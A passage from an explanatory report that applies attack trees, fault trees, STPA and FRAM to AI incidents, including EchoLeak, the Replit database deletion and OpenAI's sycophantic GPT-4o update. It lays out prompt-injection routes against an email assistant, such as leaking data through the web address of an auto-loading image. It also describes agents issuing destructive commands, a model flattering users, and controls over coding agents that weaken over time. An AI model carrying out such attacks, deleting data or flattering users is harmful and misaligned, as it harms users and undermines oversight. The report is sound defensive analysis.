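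The last row is based on the evidence that Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep: logs of all the system's inputs and outputs, documentation of changes to it, and details of the tools it used. For Replit, investigators could tell from the logs whether the queries really came back empty and which commands the agent ran. The logs might also include the model's reasoning from before the deletion. That would be better evidence than an explanation written afterwards, although Ezell and colleagues caution that such reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its decision.

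Some of this evidence may not last long. Ezell and colleagues note that Anthropic stored organisations' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default in 2025. When Moffatt emailed the chatbot's answer to Air Canada on 5 February 2023, the conversation was 86 days old. Under a 30-day policy, the company's copy would have been deleted by then, and Moffatt's screenshot might have been the only record.

The framework is weakest on people's decisions. Ezell and colleagues drew on an aviation method that covers organisations and supervisors, but their list of system factors, which they say is not exhaustive, has no entry for a decision to release a model. An investigator could learn what OpenAI knew before the launch from the test results they ask for, but would still have to ask who weighed those results against the testers' doubts and whether the testers had the power to delay the release.

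## Attack trees and fault trees, worked on AI incidents

Ezell and colleagues' three kinds of cause help an investigator decide what to record, but they don't show how the causes combined. Attack trees and fault trees are two ways to work that out. In each, the analyst starts with one event at the top, such as a thief opening a safe or a company losing its database, and lists the events that could cause it. The analyst then breaks those events down the same way until they are simple enough to estimate or prevent.

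Attack trees and fault trees look much alike because both use gates to connect each event to the ones below it. An OR gate requires only one of the lower events to happen, while an AND gate requires all of them. The events in an attack tree are things someone would have to do to reach a goal, whereas those in a fault tree are things that would have to go wrong.

### What an attack costs

*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) explains the method using the example of opening a safe. A thief could pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or have it installed badly so that it is easy to open later. Any of these is enough, so they sit under an OR gate. One way to learn the combination is to eavesdrop on the owner. The thief must both listen to a conversation and get the owner to say the combination during it, so these two steps sit under an AND gate.

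The analyst gives each of the lowest events a cost and works upward. An attacker has to pay for everything under an AND gate but only for one of the events under an OR gate, and will presumably choose the cheapest:

cost at an AND gate = sum of the costs below it

cost at an OR gate = lowest of the costs below it

In Schneier's example, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the safe's combination. If the owner pays that person enough to raise the necessary bribe to $80,000, the thief switches to a $60,000 attack, presumably hiring thugs to make threats. Bribery is then $60,000 more expensive, but the safe is only $40,000 more expensive to open.

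Schneier also drew a tree for PGP, a program that encrypts email. The tree included attacks much easier than breaking the key, such as recording what the user types, and a longer key doesn't prevent them. Yet people who worried about PGP's security generally focused on key length. A company that spends its whole security budget on making a model resist malicious instructions could be making a similar mistake.

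### A tree for an email assistant

Suppose an attacker wants private data from the mailbox of someone who uses an AI assistant. The tree below is an outline, with each event's parts indented beneath it. The costs are illustrative.

- Obtain private data from the mailbox (OR): $2,400
  - Make the assistant leak it (AND): $2,400
    - Put instructions where the assistant will read them (OR): $100
      - Send the user an email: $100
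      - Plant them on a web page the assistant will visit: $1,500
    - Write instructions that the assistant will follow: $2,000
    - Get the data out (OR): $300
      - Through an image that loads automatically: $300
      - Through a message that the assistant sends: $500
  - Log in as the user (AND): $7,000
    - Steal the password: $3,000
    - Get past the second login check: $4,000
  - Bribe an employee who can read the mailbox: $20,000

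The image can leak private data because the assistant can write the data into the image's web address. When the user's software fetches the image, it sends that address to the attacker's server.

EchoLeak followed the first branch. The cheapest version of that branch costs $2,400 ($100 + $2,000 + $300), which is also the cost of the whole attack. The company can now test defences on the tree before paying for them.

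| Defence | Cheapest remaining attack | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | Email, with the data leaving through an image | $2,400 |
| Stop images from loading automatically | Email, with the data leaving in a message | $2,600 |
| Filter incoming email, so that getting instructions through costs $5,000 | Web page, with the data leaving through an image | $3,800 |
| Train the model so that writing instructions it will follow costs $4,000 | Email, with the data leaving through an image | $4,400 |
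| Stop images from loading and allow messages only to approved addresses | Stolen login | $7,000 |

The email filter adds $4,900 to the cost of one route but only $1,400 to the cost of the attack, because the attacker switches to a web page. Blocking images does almost nothing by itself, but combined with the limit on messages it closes the whole branch, so the attacker has to steal a login instead of using the assistant. This assumes that the company has found every exit. If it has missed one, the assistant may still be the cheapest way in.

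These costs are for an attack on one company, but an attacker may have many targets. The attacker can reuse the instructions and the server that collects the data, which together cost $2,300. Spread over 1,000 companies with the same assistant, that is $2.30 per company, so an attack on one company costs little more than the $100 email. A stolen password, by contrast, works at only one company. An analyst who treats every attack as a separate project will therefore underestimate how attractive a widely used assistant is to attackers.

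A tree also helps test the claim that an attacker must get through every stage. In this tree, no single event is necessary, because an attacker who can't steal the data through the assistant can still log in or bribe an employee. Getting the assistant to follow instructions is necessary only within the first branch.

The tree doesn't fix the order of steps either. An AND gate shows that the attacker needs both a password and a way past the second check, but not which comes first. Some steps must still come before others, because the assistant can't follow instructions before it has read them, but the analyst doesn't have to force every attack into the same sequence.

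An attack tree drops the kill chain's fixed order but still assumes an adversary with a goal. Schneier writes that the attacker's skill, money and tolerance for risk determine which branches matter. Bored graduate students are unlikely to bribe anyone, so an analyst worried only about them can usually ignore the bribery branch. Organised criminals may be willing to spend more and risk prison. The rule for OR gates also assumes that someone compares the options and picks the cheapest, which doesn't happen in an accident.

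### Published attack trees for AI systems

The most detailed recent example concerns OpenClaw, the open-source agent with 470 security advisories. In *MATRA*, Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026) imagine a developer who runs a small booking service and uses OpenClaw to answer customers' emails and query the company's database. They identify nine harmful outcomes and draw trees showing what could lead to them.

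In one tree, a malicious customer sends a support email with hidden instructions in an attachment. The attack succeeds only if the agent follows the instructions and other customers' records leave the system. Van hamme and colleagues rate likelihood as low, moderate or high instead of estimating costs. At an OR gate they take the highest rating, because an attacker will probably use the easiest route. At an AND gate they take the lowest, because every part has to succeed. They then combine likelihood with business impact to get a score from 1 to 9.

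| Outcome | Source | Defences | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' records leak | Malicious customer | None | 9 |
| Customers' records leak | Malicious customer | Sandbox with no network access | 9 |
| Customers' records leak | Malicious customer | Sandbox, approved email recipients, and removal of links that contain data | 3 |
| Heavy queries disrupt the booking service | Competitor | None | 9 |
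| Heavy queries disrupt the booking service | Competitor | Limits on queries | 3 |
| Booking records become wrong | Agent's own mistake | None | 6 |
| Booking records become wrong | Agent's own mistake | Read-only access to the database | 3 |

The sandbox doesn't change the score for leaked records. It stops commands inside it from reaching the internet, but the attacker still has two other ways to get the records out, because the tool that sends messages runs outside the sandbox and the developer's chat app fetches images automatically. The other part of the attack is still rated high after all the defences are in place, because a support agent has to read what customers send.

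These scores come from expert judgement about an invented company, so they aren't evidence of how often such leaks happen. The rule for OR gates can also make a system look safer than it is. If an agent has five exits and each has an independent 20% chance of working, at least one will work 67% of the time, but the rule would give the group the rating of a single exit. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that their method may underestimate risk where several moderate routes interact, and recommend also looking at all the routes together.

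The last outcome in the table has no attacker. The developer asks the agent to cancel all unpaid bookings older than 90 days. The agent writes a database command that leaves out the word "unpaid", so it cancels the paid bookings too. Customers get cancellation notices, and the payment system tries to issue refunds. Read-only access would have prevented this, but the agent then couldn't have cancelled the unpaid bookings either. Van hamme and colleagues also suggest having a person confirm each change before it becomes final.

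They use almost the same tree for this mistake as for an attack, but replace manipulation with unexpected behaviour by the model. Since there is no attacker whose skill they can rate, they estimate how likely the agent is to make the mistake by itself, which effectively makes the diagram a fault tree.

Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) bring some of the order back in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, which analyses an AI assistant for patients and clinicians. Their trees cover interference with medical procedures, leaks of health records and loss of access to the system. Every attack has preconditions, such as control over what reaches the model, followed by the attack itself, such as a prompt injection. A sequential AND gate joins the two and requires them to happen in that order. This is close to a two-stage model, but each stage can contain many alternatives.

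Nagaraja and Bahsi also attach defences to the tree and recalculate how easy each route is. They found that ordinary hacking, attacks on the model and malicious prompts often came together in a few main routes with shared choke points. By protecting one of these points, a hospital could make several attacks harder at once. It is unclear how far this applies to other systems. In the one they modelled, a single component coordinates all the tools, so we would expect many routes to pass through it.

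*Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026) also uses attack trees for a healthcare system, with misdiagnosis among the attacker's goals. It ranks the risks by likelihood and impact, and factors the medical knowledge an attacker would need into the likelihood. This is sensible because someone who can break into a hospital's assistant may not know how to change its advice in a way a doctor would believe.

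### Fault trees and minimal cut sets

Bell Laboratories developed fault trees in the early 1960s to analyse the US Air Force's Minuteman missile, according to *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015). The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission later taught the method to its staff and contractors, and turned the course into the *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981).

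The analyst chooses an unwanted top event and looks for its immediate causes, one small step at a time. Suppose a device sends no signal. Either it received an input and failed to pass it on, or it received no input. An analyst who goes straight to the missing input will overlook the possibility that the device is broken. The analyst stops at basic events, which the tree doesn't divide further.

A minimal cut set is a smallest combination of basic events that is enough to cause the top event. If any event in the set doesn't happen, that combination no longer causes it. Vesely and colleagues give the example of a reactor that gets its water from two pumps through one valve. The water stops if the valve fails closed or if both pumps fail, so there are two minimal cut sets:

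{valve fails closed} and {pump 1 fails, pump 2 fails}

A third combination, in which the valve and one pump fail, would also stop the water. It isn't minimal, because the valve's failure alone is enough.

The same method works for a coding agent. The top event is that something the agent does causes a company to permanently lose production data, the live data its customers depend on. The probabilities are illustrative.

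- The company permanently loses production data (AND)
  - The agent issues a destructive command: 0.01 a year
  - The agent has write access to production data: 0.5
  - The company has no usable backup: 0.1

If the three events are independent, the chance of a permanent loss is:

0.01 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.0005 a year

That is one loss in 2,000 years for a single company, or one every two years among 1,000 similar companies. The tree's only minimal cut set contains all three events, so the company can prevent the loss by reliably preventing any one of them.

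Now suppose the database and its backups are in the same cloud account, and the agent has a 0.001 chance each year of deleting the whole account. This adds a second minimal cut set, which has only one event. The total risk rises to about 0.0015 a year, and two-thirds of it comes from the new event. Vesely and colleagues advise looking at the smallest cut sets first, because each extra event a combination needs usually makes it much less likely. An engineer who wants no single failure to be disastrous can check that no cut set has only one event.

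Whether the Replit deletion counts as a near miss depends on the tree's top event. The agent had write access and issued a destructive command, but Lemkin's rollback worked, so the incident was a near miss in a tree for permanent data loss. The top event did happen in a tree for loss of access to live data, where the cut set would not include backup failure. An analyst who drew only the first tree might conclude that the safeguards had worked, although Lemkin had lost the use of the database.

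Replit decided to separate development and production databases, which affects the probability of the second event. If separation reduced the chance of write access from 0.5 to 0.02, the risk of permanent loss would fall from 0.0005 to 0.00002 a year, whatever led the agent to issue the command.

After an incident, an investigator needs to know which combination of basic events occurred, and sometimes more than one did. For example, the agent might have wiped a database that had no backup and then deleted the account. *Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) applies a formal theory of causation to such questions. It shows how minimal cut sets lead to the actual causes of a failure and gives algorithms for finding them. The investigator still has to establish from logs which basic events took place.

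### Common causes

The figure of 0.0005 depends on the three events being independent. Suppose the same agent can also damage the backups. On an ordinary day, the company might still have only a 0.1 chance of finding that its backup doesn't work. But on the day the agent issues a destructive command, it may well delete or overwrite the backup too. If this raises the chance of having no usable backup to 0.8, the calculation becomes:

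0.01 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.004 a year

The risk is eight times higher, although the tree looks the same. Among 1,000 similar companies, there would now be four losses a year instead of one every two years.

The agent is a common cause, a single source of several failures that the analyst might have treated as separate. Vesely and colleagues give the examples of an operator who sets all the sensors wrongly and a broken steam pipe that disables all the instruments in a control panel. They warn that calculations that assume independence give the best case, and that the true risk may be much higher.

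For events that depend on each other, they recommend writing the dependence into the tree. The third event would become "the company has no usable backup, given that the agent has issued a destructive command". The analyst can then safely multiply the probabilities, but has to estimate the conditional probability, 0.8, rather than the unconditional 0.1. Routine backup tests won't provide the 0.8, because nobody is deleting anything during them.

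Vesely and colleagues also describe a systematic search for common causes. The analyst labels each basic event with what it depends on, such as a manufacturer, a location or a maintenance worker, and looks for cut sets in which every event has the same label. For an AI agent, useful labels would include the login, the cloud provider and the underlying model. If one login opens both the database and the backups, the company can move the backups to an account that the agent can't use.

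An AI reviewer may be less effective if it uses the same model as the agent it checks. Suppose a second agent reviews every command and misses 10% of the destructive ones. If its mistakes are independent of the first agent's, it reduces the risk tenfold. But if both agents use the same model, the reviewer may approve the same commands that the first agent misjudged, and if it misses 80% of them, it removes only a fifth of the risk. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) lists dependence among agents as one way that a network of agents can become unreliable. It also recommends independent permission checks that an agent can't waive.

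An attacker can be a common cause too. A fault tree can include attacks, for example by putting prompt injection and an honest mistake under an OR gate as two possible causes of the destructive command. But someone who plants a command to destroy a database will probably go after the backups as well, so the figure of 0.1 is wrong for the attack branch even if it is right for mistakes. Vesely and colleagues suggest that an analysis of a submarine's loss might separate hostile attack from routine operation. A company with a coding agent could do the same and give each branch its own probabilities.

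These probabilities don't have to be exact. Vesely and colleagues usually want to know whether a failure rate is about one in 100,000 or one in a million, and they write that extreme precision "is not believed". A difference between 0.0005 and 0.0006 would mean nothing here, but an eightfold increase matters even when the estimates are rough.

### Estimating how often a model fails

An engineer can estimate how often a pump breaks from records of similar pumps. An AI model's failure rate is less obvious, because a model doesn't wear out. The guidelines for aviation software deliberately leave out failure probabilities and instead set out a strict process for developers to find errors.

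Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, shows how a fault tree could include a trained model. The example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a restricted area. A neural network looks for "No Entry" signs in video from an onboard camera. The system is allowed to miss at most one warning in 1,000 flight hours. An earlier fault tree had divided this allowance among the system's parts and given missed signs a share of 0.0004 per flight. Pai halves this to 0.0002 to account for the average number of signs and flight length, then works out how often the network may miss a sign in a single image.

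For a model that no longer learns, Pai defines the probability of failure by adding up the probabilities of all the inputs that the model gets wrong:

P(failure) = sum of P(x) over every input x to which the model responds incorrectly

The result depends on both the model and where people use it. Suppose a detector misses every snow-covered sign and no others. If 1% of the signs it encounters are covered in snow, it fails 1% of the time. At a northern airport in winter, the same model might fail 20% of the time.

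A company can therefore take the 0.01 for its coding agent from someone else's experience only if its own agent does similar work, and it would have to estimate the figure again after giving the agent new tasks. Language models also usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can lead to a safe command one day and a destructive one the next. And an attacker can search for inputs that the model gets wrong, so a failure rate from ordinary use is very weak evidence of how the agent will perform under attack.

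### A fault tree for the GPT-4o update

The data-loss tree has no adversary unless the analyst adds one, and the arithmetic is the same whether the agent misunderstood its task or the user typed the wrong name. The tree does need events that someone can recognise as faults. Deleting a live database is clearly a fault, but faults are harder to find in OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o, where the parts largely did what they were designed to do.

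In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) decided against fault trees for a related reason. They were studying how an AI company could lose control of coding agents it uses internally. In their view, fault trees trace harm to the failure of individual parts, and so miss dangers from interactions between parts that work. They also object that the method assumes a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have.

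The first objection is a little unfair to the 1981 handbook, which distinguishes faults from failures. If an attendant raises a drawbridge at the wrong moment, the bridge has worked properly, but its opening is still a fault. In another example, a general in the American Civil War sent three messengers with successive versions of an order, and all three arrived, but in the wrong sequence. No messenger failed, but the mix-up still affected the battle. A fault tree can include both events.

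A fault tree can also include a bad requirement. Pai counts errors in requirements and unintended interactions among the possible causes of a system's failure. The car industry takes a similar approach to automated driving. Its standard ISO 21448 recommends an adapted fault tree called Cause Tree Analysis, alongside STPA and statistical analysis, according to *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (2025). This kind of safety analysis looks for inadequate functions as well as parts that break.

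An analyst could therefore draw this tree for GPT-4o:

- OpenAI releases a model that flatters its users (AND)
  - Training produces such a model (AND)
    - A new signal rewards answers that users like
    - Together with other changes, it weakens the signal that had limited flattery
  - The review does not stop the release (AND)
    - No test used to approve launches measures sycophancy
    - The people who decide give more weight to users' approval than to testers' doubts

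This is a reasonable summary of what happened, and it suggests that OpenAI could probably have prevented the release either by testing for sycophancy before launch or by waiting until someone had looked into the testers' doubts. On this evidence, fault trees can describe an incident in which nothing broke.

But an analyst who counts missing checks as basic events gives up much of what makes a fault tree useful, most obviously its help in anticipating failures. The analyst can easily add "no test measures sycophancy" after users have complained about a sycophantic model, but before the launch would have had to pick that test out of all the others OpenAI wasn't running. Vesely and colleagues say that a fault tree covers only the faults its analyst considers most credible, but the list of possible missing checks has no natural end.

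The probabilities also stop being useful. A pump fails on some days and works on others, so an engineer can estimate how often two pumps will fail together. OpenAI's missing test was missing every time, so that failure had a probability of 1, and multiplying by 1 does not reduce the risk. There is no obvious record from which to estimate how often a company overlooks a test it will turn out to need.

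Flattery is also a matter of degree, but a basic event in a standard fault tree either happens or doesn't. So the analyst has to decide how much flattery counts as a fault and how far the older training signal has to weaken before it stops limiting flattery. Nobody had set these thresholds in April 2025. A gradual loss of control over coding agents would raise the same problem, which is why the second objection by Carlucci and colleagues is harder to answer than the first.

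Finally, the tree does little to explain why the people at OpenAI decided as they did. An analyst can write "the review does not stop the release" in a box and divide it further. But the decision depended on what information reached the people making it, how they interpreted it and what they believed the model was doing, and these are hard to express as a combination of faults.

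## STPA, worked on an AI incident

In STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), the analyst begins with the questions about people and information that the fault tree left open. Leveson and Thomas's handbook on the method (2018) treats safety as a problem of control. A system stays safe only if certain constraints hold. Aircraft must keep a minimum distance apart, for example, and air traffic controllers enforce this by telling pilots where to fly. On this view, an accident happens because nobody enforced a constraint or because someone enforced it badly.

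### Accidents in which every part works

This can happen even when every part of a system works. Leveson and Thomas give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, which had to shut off its descent engines as soon as it landed. Sensors in its legs were meant to detect the landing, but they also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. This was normal, but nobody had included it in the software's requirements. The software treated the false signals as a landing and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface.

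Engineers have traditionally studied the parts of a system separately and then combined the results. Leveson and Thomas argue that this works only if the parts behave the same way alone as they do together, and if there are no feedback loops between them. The GPT-4o update fails the first condition, because each of OpenAI's changes had looked beneficial on its own. It probably fails the second too, because users' ratings of ChatGPT's answers helped train the next model, whose answers users would then rate.

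Feedback is the information a controller uses to decide what to do, and a controller can be a person, an organisation or a program. Google describes one of its own outages, in which a program received wrong feedback. The program monitors how much computing capacity each internal service uses, and reduces the quota of any service that consistently uses less than it has. In 2021 the usage figure it received for one critical service was much too low. The program calculated a new quota as its designers intended, but the result was far below what the service needed.

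The program waited several weeks before making the cut so that someone could intervene. Nobody did, because nobody received notice of it, and the cut caused a significant outage. Google's engineers had worked hard on the formula for adjusting quotas but understood its inputs less well. This weakness seems to be common. Holthaus writes in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that teams new to STPA often have missing or inadequate feedback in their designs.

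### The four steps

*STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025) explains the method with the example of an engineer who has to decide whether to return a failing online service to its previous version.

| Step | What the analyst does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Losses and hazards | Lists the outcomes nobody can accept and the states of the system that could lead to them | Loss: customers stop trusting the service. Hazard: the service returns errors. |
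| 2. Control structure | Draws who can command what, and what feedback they receive | The engineer can order a rollback, and sees error reports, recent releases and customers' complaints. |
| 3. Unsafe control actions | Looks for situations in which each command, or its absence, would lead to a hazard | The engineer does not order a rollback while the service is returning errors. |
| 4. Loss scenarios | Looks for reasons why that could happen | Two teams share responsibility for alerts, and each expects the other to respond. |

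A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss in the worst conditions. A system can stay in a hazardous state for a long time without an accident. The wrong quota put Google's system in this state for weeks before the outage, so engineers would have had time to prevent the outage if they had known.

A control action can be unsafe in four ways:

- The controller does not give a command that the system needs.
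- The controller gives a command that leads to a hazard.
- The controller gives a command too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The controller stops a command too soon or applies it for too long.

Whether a command is safe depends on the situation. For example, a rollback is usually a sensible response to errors, but it can make matters worse if the previous version no longer works with the rest of the system.

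For each unsafe control action, the analyst looks for causes in four places. The controller may have decided badly despite accurate feedback, or the feedback may have been wrong, late or missing. The controller may have given the right command, but it never arrived, or it arrived and had no effect. Each cause is a loss scenario, and the analyst writes a requirement that would prevent it.

### The control structure behind the GPT-4o update

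For the GPT-4o update, we can start with two losses: users may be harmed by the model's advice or by emotional reliance on it, and they may lose trust in ChatGPT. The hazard is that the public is using a model that gives people the answers they want even when those answers are bad for them. This would lead to the first loss if, for example, someone asked whether to stop taking a medicine and the model praised the idea.

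Two constraints follow from the hazard. OpenAI must not release such a model, and if it does, it must notice and withdraw the model before anyone is harmed. In their study of coding agents, Carlucci and colleagues also use one constraint to prevent a hazard and another to specify what to do if it occurs.

The five-part control structure below is reconstructed from OpenAI's accounts. They don't give the company's chain of command, so "leadership" here means whoever made the launch decision.

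| Part | What it controls | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Company leadership | Tells the training team what to improve, and launches, delays or withdraws updates | Test results, evaluators' comments, and users' reactions during the trial and after launch |
| Training team | Chooses the reward signals and their weights, and writes the system prompt | Test results and users' ratings |
| Evaluators | Choose the tests, and can block a launch on some safety grounds | The model's answers |
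| Model | Influences users through its answers | Users' messages and saved memories |
| Users | Direct the model through their requests | The model's answers |

The model and its users each control the other to some extent. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) point out in *From Silos to Systems* that an AI system can control or be controlled, depending on how people use it. Someone who asks ChatGPT to shorten a letter controls the model, but if the same person asks whether to leave a job and follows the answer, the model has much more control.

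The next step is to find unsafe control actions. Here is one of each type:

| Type | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Not given | Leadership does not delay the update when the model is sycophantic. |
| Given | The training team adds a reward for thumbs-up ratings when this weakens the signal that limits flattery. |
| Wrong time | Leadership withdraws the update too late, after people have relied on it for days. |
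| Wrong duration | Evaluators stop the trial before the effects of longer use can appear. |

The first and third happened, and the second is consistent with OpenAI's early assessment of the cause. The fourth may have happened, but OpenAI has not said how long the trial lasted. It did admit that it "focused too much on short-term feedback" and did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. An analyst who ran STPA before the launch would list all four anyway, because the purpose is to prevent them.

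Whether a withdrawal comes too late depends on a simple condition:

time to notice + time to decide + time to carry out < time until harm

For GPT-4o, about five days passed between the start of the rollout on Thursday and the end of the rollback around Tuesday. Someone in a crisis could act on a flattering answer within a few minutes. Even a much faster rollback wouldn't protect that person, so a company that relies on withdrawing bad updates is accepting some harm. Most of the protection has to come from the decision whether to launch.

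### Why leadership launched the update

In the first unsafe control action, leadership does not delay a sycophantic update. One possible cause is that leadership had accurate feedback but misjudged it. This is part of what happened, because leadership knew of the testers' vague doubts but gave more weight to good numbers.

The numbers were probably the bigger problem. OpenAI says that in such trials it looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers users prefer, and patterns of use. These largely measure whether people like a model. A flattering model could easily do better on them than an honest one, so the trial was a poor way to detect flattery, and its good results may even have come from the flattery.

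OpenAI had also used thumbs-up ratings to train the model, so it was checking the result partly with the same kind of rating. If users tend to reward flattery, the training makes the model more flattering, and the flattery then improves its results in the trial. More ratings would not have helped, because the ratings were genuine but showed only that people liked the model, and OpenAI was using them as evidence that it was good for people.

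OpenAI had useful information about sycophancy that never became part of its launch process. Its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and its researchers were studying related problems, including emotional reliance. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy, but a new model did not have to pass a test for it before launch.

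The other two places to look for causes matter more for the late withdrawal. The rollback was slow because OpenAI's engineers spread it out to keep the service stable. The new system prompt went out quickly but had only a partial effect.

The analyst can now write a requirement for each loss scenario and compare it with the changes OpenAI announced.

| Loss scenario | Requirement | OpenAI's announced change |
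|---|---|---|
| The trial counts flattery as success. | The launch decision must include a measure of sycophancy that does not depend on users' approval. | Add tests for sycophancy to the launch process |
| Good numbers outweigh testers' vague worries. | Someone must look into such worries before the launch. | Block launches on such grounds even when the numbers look good |
| The trial misses the effects of longer use. | Some trials must follow users for long enough to see these effects. | Improve the trials, and sometimes let volunteers test a model before launch |
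| Research on known risks does not affect launches. | Someone must be responsible for turning known risks into launch tests. | Improve tests of whether models follow the Model Spec |

OpenAI's changes match the first two requirements well. The match with the third is weaker, because people who volunteer to test ChatGPT may enjoy flattery as much as anyone else, and OpenAI did not say it would follow these volunteers for longer. For the fourth, OpenAI promised better tests but did not say who would decide which risks to test for.

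### What the other methods would not have prompted

An analyst using the seven phases might have looked for false ratings. After finding none, the analyst would have had no reason to ask what the real ratings were evidence of.

The fault tree came closer. It listed the missing test and the decision to trust users' approval as separate events in a branch about the review, and put the new reward signal in a branch about training. The control structure shows users' ratings going to both the training team and leadership, which makes it easier to see that the trial was not an independent check on the training. The tree also ended with the release, so it didn't cover the late withdrawal, and it gave the analyst no reason to ask what OpenAI's own researchers knew.

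An analyst could add all of this to the fault tree. They might even have found the link between the reward signal and the trial by using the 1981 handbook's search for common causes, if they had already labelled both with the ratings they depended on. STPA's advantage is that it routinely requires the analyst to ask about each controller's feedback.

This analysis benefits from hindsight. Its starting hazard already described sycophancy, whereas an analyst in early April 2025 would have had to pick that from many possible problems with a model's behaviour. Google uses STPA to look ahead and has a separate method, CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory), for past incidents. Applying STPA to a famous incident can demonstrate the method but can't show that it would have prevented the incident.

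But sycophancy was already a known hazard in April 2025. Before the launch, an analyst could have gone through the Model Spec and asked, for each behaviour it discourages, how leadership would find out if the new model behaved that way. For sycophancy, the answer would have been that a tester might notice. The analyst would probably have found many similar gaps, and we can't know whether OpenAI would have closed this one in time.

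### Earlier uses on AI

Most early applications of STPA to machine learning dealt with vehicles and robots. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong et al., 2023) surveyed 31 papers and found that most analysed a system only in operation, while just two also modelled how it was developed. An analyst who followed the majority would have included GPT-4o and its users in the control structure but left out the training team and the launch decision, where the trouble began. The paper recommends that the control structure also include data collection, training and even the layers inside the model.

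Rismani and colleagues took a similar approach in three case studies. The first covered a linear regression model, under development in the Netherlands, that warns doctors when a premature baby may be getting sepsis. The second covered a Canadian project in which a system learns to adjust insulin doses for people with diabetes. The third covered image generators that artists use to draw storyboards for videos. The lead author's sources ranged from a single meeting and a published paper for the sepsis system to eight interviews and a 15-person workshop for the image generators.

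The paper draws three control diagrams for each of three systems. For the sepsis system, the diagram depends on hospital policy. If doctors may ignore the warnings, the system only advises them. If the hospital requires them to use it, the system constrains their decisions, and a doctor who doesn't understand the reason for a warning might order the wrong test.

A common cause in the three cases was missing feedback between teams. For example, the developers of an image generator often use a dataset that other people collected years earlier, and have no way to report problems to those people. Rismani and colleagues also found a type of loss scenario that they consider unique to AI, in which retraining, an update or wider use changes what a system does faster than its safeguards can adapt. The GPT-4o update fits this description well, although it wasn't one of their cases.

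Rismani and colleagues concluded that the four steps work for AI but that analysts need to define loss more broadly. For the image generators, they listed loss of creativity and diversity alongside loss of quality. They checked their hazards against the literature and with experts, but the case studies don't show how often these hazards lead to harm.

### A coding agent inside an AI company

Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA and two related methods to a coding agent at a generic AI company. They based their description of the company on regulations and on documents published by AI developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

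Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) is a method for checking whether a written plan for controlling a system is complete. Applying it to the public documents produced a control model with 21 rows and revealed about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. The documents cover technical controls such as access limits and code review fairly thoroughly, but they are much less specific about who is in charge. Four important tasks have no named owner, including reporting incidents and deciding when to pause or restrict the agent. One controller can expand the agent's use before an audit, but the documents name no controller who can reduce it.

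These are gaps in what companies publish, and the companies may well have filled them internally. But two of the tasks with no published owner, assessing catastrophic risk and producing quarterly summaries, correspond to legal obligations, so outsiders should be able to check who does them.

For the STPA itself, Carlucci and colleagues used a smaller structure with three controllers: the safety and security staff, the software engineers and the agent. They concentrated on an unsafe control action in which the safety staff order the agent to stop only after it has done something harmful. The staff may know what to do but have to wait for approval, or the warning may reach them late. Nothing has broken in either case, and the command would have been right if it had come earlier.

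The condition from the GPT-4o analysis appears again here, with much less time to respond. One gap they identified was that nobody had shown whether a 30-minute monitoring delay is short enough for how fast an agent acts. If an agent took one action every ten seconds, for example, it would complete 180 actions before the warning arrived. A company could shorten the delay, slow the agent down, or require approval before irreversible actions.

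They used the third method, FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method), to study how controls that work on paper can weaken through ordinary use. The analyst divides the work into activities, such as writing code, reviewing it and monitoring the agent, and considers how normal variation in one affects the others. Suppose that, over several months, a company grants more exceptions to its access rules and removes alerts that have never caught anything, while the same number of reviewers check more and more code. Each change is reasonable on its own, but they all come from the same pressure to work faster and all reduce safety, so the layers of protection weaken together.

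Carlucci and colleagues found three other patterns of this type. A new model can replace the old one overnight while the monitoring is still set up for its predecessor. The agent's code can gradually become the standard for judging its later work. Reviewers who read the agent's explanation along with its code may confirm the explanation instead of judging the code independently.

FRAM might also have helped analysts ask whether ChatGPT had become more agreeable gradually, over several updates. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If each had made the model slightly more agreeable, a review that compared each update only with the previous one could have approved them all. There is no evidence that this happened, but an STPA of a single launch would be unlikely to find it.

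The evidence for drift inside AI companies is still limited. Analysts are meant to base a FRAM analysis on how people actually work, but Carlucci and colleagues had only public descriptions of how people are supposed to work. To test for drift, a company would need records over time, such as the number and age of its access exceptions and the amount of code per reviewer.

### What STPA cost and found at Google

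Google has published more than most companies about how much work STPA takes. Its engineers first used the method in 2020 and began training staff the next year. Google reports that an analysis of one of its most complex systems takes engineer-weeks, and that its analyses have found hundreds of scenarios that could lead to an outage or other loss.

The most detailed example concerns a system that adds road closures to Google Maps. In Google's *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, a 2025 podcast, the engineer Theo Klein recalls that colleagues had looked at the design and were ready to go ahead. Klein asked the developers for an hour and a half, and they found about three flaws, then asked for another session. Five engineers eventually spent about 27 hours between them analysing roughly a fifth of the control structure and fixing the seven flaws they found. The fixes were quick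 because they only had to rewrite a design document. Klein and colleagues estimate that the same flaws would have taken months of work to fix if they had been found after launch.

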